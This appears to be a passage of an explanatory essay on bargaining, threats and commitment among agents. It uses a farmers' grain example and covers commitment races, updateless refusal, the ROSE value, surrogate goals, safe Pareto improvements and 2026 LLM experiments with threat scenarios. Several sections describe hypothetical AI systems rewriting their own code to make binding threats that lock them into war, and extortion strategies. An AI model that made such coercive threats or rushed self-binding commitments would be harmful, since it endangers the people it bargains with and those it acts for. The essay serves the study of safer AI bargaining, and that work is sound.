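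Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Coin Game, plain payoff-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Agents in these games could not demand a larger share by threatening to ruin both sides, so the results don't show which of the barn's many equilibria agents who could do so would choose.

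Language models may have more trouble cooperating in one-shot games. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2026 comparison of four ways to sustain cooperation among them: repetition, reputation, mediators and binding contracts. Models that were better at reasoning defected more readily when they played only once.

When readable programs help players cooperate, the cooperation may harm other people. If the players are competing shops, for example, their cooperation is collusion. Kalai and colleagues note that even a promise to match any competitor's price, which sounds good for customers, can lead every shop to charge the monopoly price.

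## 2018 to 2026: Racing to commit, refusing threats and making them less harmful

In the harvest example, submitting a program first is worth nine sacks to either farmer, so each wants to submit before the other, even if that leaves no time to think about what to write. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that such haste could be disastrous, especially for AI systems that can change their own code.

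### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo argues that agents are both "bullies" and "cowards" if they choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their present options came about. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore exploit the other.

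Being first depends more on what each agent knows about the other when it chooses than on clock time. If B works out that A is bound to threaten him, he may start preparing to give in while she is still asleep. Thinking about A can therefore leave him with less grain, so he may do better to bind himself before he thinks about her at all.

Rushing to commit also makes a clash more likely. Suppose each farmer makes a binding demand at a random moment of the day, and news takes an hour to travel between them. The chance that each commits before hearing from the other is about 8 per cent. If both rush to commit within the first two hours, the chance is 75 per cent.

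Commitments that look purely defensive can clash too. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution allows, while the other defines it using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into war.

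This could happen with the channel. It would bring in 12 sacks, but suppose B has no use for more than six. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them six each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, so A gets eight sacks and B gets four. If A has bound herself to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, they demand 14 sacks between them, and each thinks the other is the bully.

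Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may not see this coming, because the pressure to commit early acts on them before they have become wise enough. People seldom ruin themselves this way, partly because they can't bind themselves at will. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she couldn't make the threat binding, whereas a program could do so by altering its own code.

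Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is a big one, and others have tried to dismiss it. An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent system could resist such pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

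Parfit's desert island case contains an early example of such a race. Parfit says the owner foolishly failed to threaten to ignore any change in the slave's disposition. If he had done so, the slave would have needed to bind himself even earlier to ignore threats of that kind, and the owner could have tried to forestall that too. Each new commitment repeats the original contest one level up, so adding commitments doesn't settle who wins.

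### Never giving in

Some decision theorists think B can avoid this contest by reasoning in a way that makes him a bad target. Their idea is easiest to see without a threat. Suppose a stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, provided he has correctly predicted that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $450 on average (half of $1,000 minus half of $100), but once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs you $100.

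An updateless agent pays, because it works out which policy was best given its original beliefs and follows that policy whatever it learns. Functional decision theory often gives similar advice, because it treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others may already have predicted.

If A can read B's policy before she makes her demand, B ends up with 10 sacks if his policy is to refuse and 4 if it is to sign. An updateless B therefore refuses, and he would still refuse even if she made the demand by mistake and he knew she would burn the barn.

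This is close to Gauthier's early view about the coconut, and Parfit's objection to it still applies. The benefits of the policy give B a reason to become such a person, but they don't show that refusing is rational when it will ruin him.

Even when refusal is judged as a policy, its value depends on how many threateners it deters. Suppose a fraction k of them leave a known refuser alone, and the rest make their demand anyway and burn the barn when he refuses. Refusing is then worth an average of 10k sacks to B and signing is worth 4, so he should refuse only if k is above 0.4.

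Several things could make k low. A may have committed herself before she knew anything about B, expecting him to give in. Committing would have been foolish if she had known he would refuse. Or she may make the same demand of everyone because most villagers give in. In that case, B's policy makes her threats slightly less profitable but doesn't save his grain.

Agents may also disagree about who is threatening whom. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which each driver gets 3 if both swerve and loses 9 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Suppose A announces that she will drive straight on and ignore anyone who threatens to crash into her, and B announces the same. Each takes their own driving straight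 on as the default and regards the other's refusal to swerve as a threat. As with Nozick's slave-owner, what counts as a threat depends on the baseline. A and B both sincerely ignore threats, but they use different baselines, so they crash.

### Giving in some of the time

A less rigid policy can limit the damage. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that someone who receives an unfair offer should sometimes accept it, but just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't benefit from making it. If A wants eight of the channel's 12 sacks and B thinks six would be fair, B accepts slightly less than three quarters of the time. A then averages slightly less than six sacks, so she gains nothing by asking for eight. B averages almost three, whereas a flat refusal would leave both with nothing.

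The same approach lets B deter the threat to the barn without always refusing to sign. If he signs slightly less than 62.5 per cent of the time, A averages just under 16 × 0.625, or 10 sacks, which is what she has if she makes no demand. A self-interested A who can read this policy won't make the demand. If she makes it anyway, B averages about 2.5 sacks instead of losing everything.

He does need to know how much she would lose in the fire. If she has four sacks in her cousin's loft, he can sign at most half of the time, because she will still have those four sacks after a fire. He also has to make his odds visible, because if A knows only that he sometimes signs, she may overestimate how often.

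### What updatelessness leaves open

Critics of updatelessness argue that it can't settle these contests because it relies on what an agent believed at the start. A driver who plans to watch the other car and then do whatever is best avoids a crash, but anyone who knows her plan can drive straight on. Binding herself in advance removes this weakness but risks a collision. With the payoffs above, driving straight on is better than swerving if she thinks the other driver's chance of swerving is above five in six. Two updateless drivers who each start out 90 per cent confident that the other will swerve will both bind themselves and crash.

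Defenders reply that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. The critics accept this but say that the earlier self still had to decide which of its acts should depend on what it learned. Suppose B plans to swerve if A has thrown away her steering wheel. The plan saves his life if she has already done it, but it also gives her a reason to do it. Whether he should plan to swerve depends on his beliefs about her, and her choice depends on her beliefs about him.

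Others expect superintelligent agents to find some way of avoiding mutual ruin. That would be very likely if the task stayed equally difficult as they became more intelligent. But bargaining may be like playing Go against a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve because the copy improves too. Greater intelligence helps agents find agreements, but it also helps each of them find ways to get a larger share.

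As a compromise, an agent can stay updateless about what it observes while always acting on what it works out by thinking. It then never has a reason to stop thinking, so it has less reason to join a race to commit. However, an opponent that commits without thinking can exploit the agent if the agent can deduce what the opponent has done. Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how common such opponents are.

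### Trying to make threats irrelevant to the bargain

If both sides accepted the same rule for dividing gains, they would have less reason to race to commit. Nash's rule for bargaining with threats is a poor candidate, because it rewards a side for being able to hurt the other more than itself. The ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), proposed in 2022, is an attempt to remove that reward.

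For two people who can pay each other, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Suppose A acts first and B will then do whatever is best for himself. For each act open to her, find the most that the two of them could have in total, and subtract what B could get by looking after himself. Her claim is the largest of these differences.
2. B gets whatever remains of the largest total they could achieve together.
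3. Do the same with B acting first, and give each person the average of the two results.

In the barn example, A can leave the grain alone. The total is then 20 and B could keep 10 by himself, so her claim is 10. If she burns the barn, there is nothing to claim. Acting first gives B 10 as well, so each gets 10.

Now suppose four of A's sacks are in her cousin's loft. Burning the barn would leave four sacks in total and none for B, so it would support a claim of only four. Leaving the barn alone still supports a claim of 10, and the division stays even. Nash's rule would give A 12.

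But suppose A can rig the barn so that it burns unless B hands over nine sacks. If she acts first, they can still have at most 20 in total, but B's best option is to hand over the nine sacks and keep one, so her claim rises to 19. If B acts first, each still gets 10, so the averages are 14.5 for A and 5.5 for B.

| What A can do | Nash's rule | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Burn the barn | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |
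| Burn the barn, with four sacks elsewhere | A 12, B 8 | A 10, B 10 |
| Rig the barn to burn unless B hands over nine sacks | A 10, B 10 | A 14.5, B 5.5 |

The ROSE value therefore protects B against plain destruction but not against a conditional threat, the kind that most concerned Schelling. It does limit A's profit, which is proportional to what the threat would win for her and does not grow if she makes the punishment more horrible. The same author later announced a different rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, although much of the work on it remained.

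Both sides also have to use the same rule. If A follows the ROSE value and B follows Nash's rule, they could still end up like Kokotajlo's two AI systems.

### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to make bargaining failures less harmful, since bargainers may never agree on what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces this idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the idea in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goal".

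A surrogate goal is something harmless that an agent comes to care about so that others will threaten it instead of what matters to the agent. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still give him money, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she loses nothing she originally cared about.

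People can't easily give themselves such goals, so suppose B leaves his bargaining to a steward. He picks one who is as distressed by the sight of A throwing 10 sacks of her own grain into the river as by a fire that destroys B's 10. Either act would cost A 10 sacks. Suppose the steward refuses 20 per cent of the time, whichever of the two she threatens. On average they end up with:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
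| A threatens to burn the barn | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| A threatens to throw her grain into the river | 12.8 | 5.2 |

B gains two sacks because he keeps his grain when the threat fails. A loses nothing by the change, so she has no reason to punish him for it. This is an advantage over a policy of refusal, which makes threateners worse off and may give them a reason to retaliate against anyone who adopts it. But the steward still gives in four times out of five, and surrogate goals don't help when extortion succeeds.

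A has no reason to prefer the river threat either, since both threats are equally good for her. The steward could give her one by refusing slightly more often when she threatens the barn. But if she hasn't noticed his strange attachment to her grain, those extra refusals make a fire more likely.

Carrying out either threat must also harm A about equally. If half of her grain is mouldy, she loses only five sacks by throwing it away. It is then worth threatening even when the chance of refusal is as high as 54 per cent, whereas with the barn the limit was 37.5 per cent, so B would face more threats than before. If throwing the grain in the river is worse for her than burning the barn, perhaps because the village would despise her for wasting food, she will go back to threatening to burn the barn.

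B may not know these costs. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who alone knows how much each threat would cost to carry out, including damage to reputation and reactions from third parties. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann lists this private information as one of two key obstacles. Other people's interests can also affect which threat A prefers. If B's brother also keeps grain in the barn, a fire threatens both of them while the river threatens only B, so A may still prefer the fire.

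Finally, A has to believe that the steward really cares about the river. But a steward who does care has a reason to hide it, since A can't exploit an attachment she doesn't know about. He might also want a second surrogate to draw threats away from the first. And B will be tempted to hire a steward who refuses more often, because refusal no longer harms B. If the steward refuses 40 per cent of the time, threatening the river brings A only 9.6 sacks on average, less than she gets by making no threat. If she foresees this, she won't switch to threatening the river, so B has to keep the odds of refusal as they were.

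### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how people bargain that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. People can therefore agree to the change without agreeing about what would have happened without it.

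That is useful in Chicken. Two drivers could agree to toss a coin for who swerves, which would give each an average of 3. But a driver who is 90 per cent sure that the other will swerve expects 3.6 from driving straight (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9). If both are this confident, neither will accept the coin toss.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld offer them a different agreement. Their version of the game gives B a third option, conceding, which brings A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose it by himself, because swerving is always better for him. The drivers now agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, reveal them together, and let a binding contract turn the slips into acts and payments:

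| What they choose | In the original game | Under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | A −9, B −9 | A −2, B −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | A 5, B 1 | A 5, B 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | A 1, B 5 | A 3, B 5 |
| Both swerve | A 3, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

For example, if A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A gives him 3 of her payoff of 8. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they crash, with probability 5/12, or both swerve.

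Every payoff v has become 0.5 × v + 2.5. Halving all of someone's payoffs and adding a constant doesn't change which gambles he prefers, so daring is still worthwhile only if the other side's chance of swerving is above five in six. The drivers should therefore make the same choices as before, and each does at least as well whatever those choices are. The two overconfident drivers each expect 4.3 with the contract instead of 3.6 without it, so both can sign it. They will then both write "dare" and lose 2 each on average instead of 9.

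Agreements like this don't always exist. If an outcome can't be improved for one side without hurting the other, the contract has to leave it unchanged. Two different outcomes of this kind determine the whole formula, so no payoff can change. The barn example has two such outcomes, because the farmers share all 20 sacks whether A keeps quiet or B signs, so no such contract between them can make the fire less harmful. B's steward avoids this problem because his preferences differ from B's.

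Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the players' choices. With an outsider, a safe improvement exists in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. In randomly generated games, allowing payments between the players made safe improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods had. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied commitments that people can check only afterwards, and showed that some versions of the search for a safe improvement are computationally intractable in general.

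### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when each player would want to take part. In their example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get nothing. Each principal may submit a program that insists on his or her favourite slot, expecting the other to be flexible.

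They could add a clause that applies only after such a clash. Each program works out what the two original programs would have done. If that outcome would waste a possible gain and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry out the improvement instead. Here they could settle on the third slot and get 1 each.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In Chicken, this would guarantee each driver a payoff of 1, the same as for giving way. A player loses nothing by being willing to go that far, because no efficient agreement would have given them less. But the players must be able to read each other's code and must believe that nobody will punish a program just for containing the renegotiation clause.

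They also have to trust that the clause won't change what people demand. Suppose A and B agree that when B refuses to sign, the barn will stay standing, A will keep her 10 sacks, B will keep the four he would have had by signing, and the church will get the other six. For any given pair of programs, this is no worse than a fire. But an A who would have left a known refuser alone now risks nothing by making her demand, and if she makes it, B ends up with four sacks instead of 10. He should accept the clause only if A's demands don't depend on it. The contract for Chicken avoids this problem because it shrinks the gains from daring along with the losses.

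Timing also matters, because a driver who has already thrown away her steering wheel can't sign a contract about what happens if neither swerves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that early AI systems might bargain badly even if they are capable in other ways. Such a system might bind itself before considering a safe improvement, and permanently rule one out.

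### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could act as B's steward. They had GPT-4 draft scenarios in which someone threatens the person a model acts for, then filtered and corrected them by hand, leaving 101. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. They wanted a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

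The models' ordinary behaviour was a difficulty in itself. In early trials some never gave in to any threat. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. The researchers had to write instructions that made the models more varied and more discerning before they could test anything else. They then sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared several methods:

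- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to both kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step procedure had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation in a fresh conversation with no mention of surrogate goals. In a variant, the researchers also fine-tuned the model to translate.

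Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step procedure close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The researchers also created 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, since a good steward shouldn't waste effort protecting banknotes from ordinary fires. The three-step procedure shifted the models' choices in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, fine-tuning by about 9 per cent, and the simple prompt by more than 10 per cent if the models had to answer without reasoning first.

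The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far less capable than current ones, so the exact rates matter less than the comparison between methods. The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real victim might instead run advertisements to counter the rumours, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

The experiment tested only the victim's side. Surrogate goals reduce harm only if threateners notice them, believe in them and switch targets, but every threat in the experiment came from a prepared scenario. A fuller test would let one model inspect the other's instructions before choosing between the two threats, and would count how often it still chose the harmful one.

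Work on the threatener's side and on timing has only begun. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how to test whether models endorse commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. By mid-2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its first such tests and was building a benchmark of how well models reason about safe Pareto improvements.
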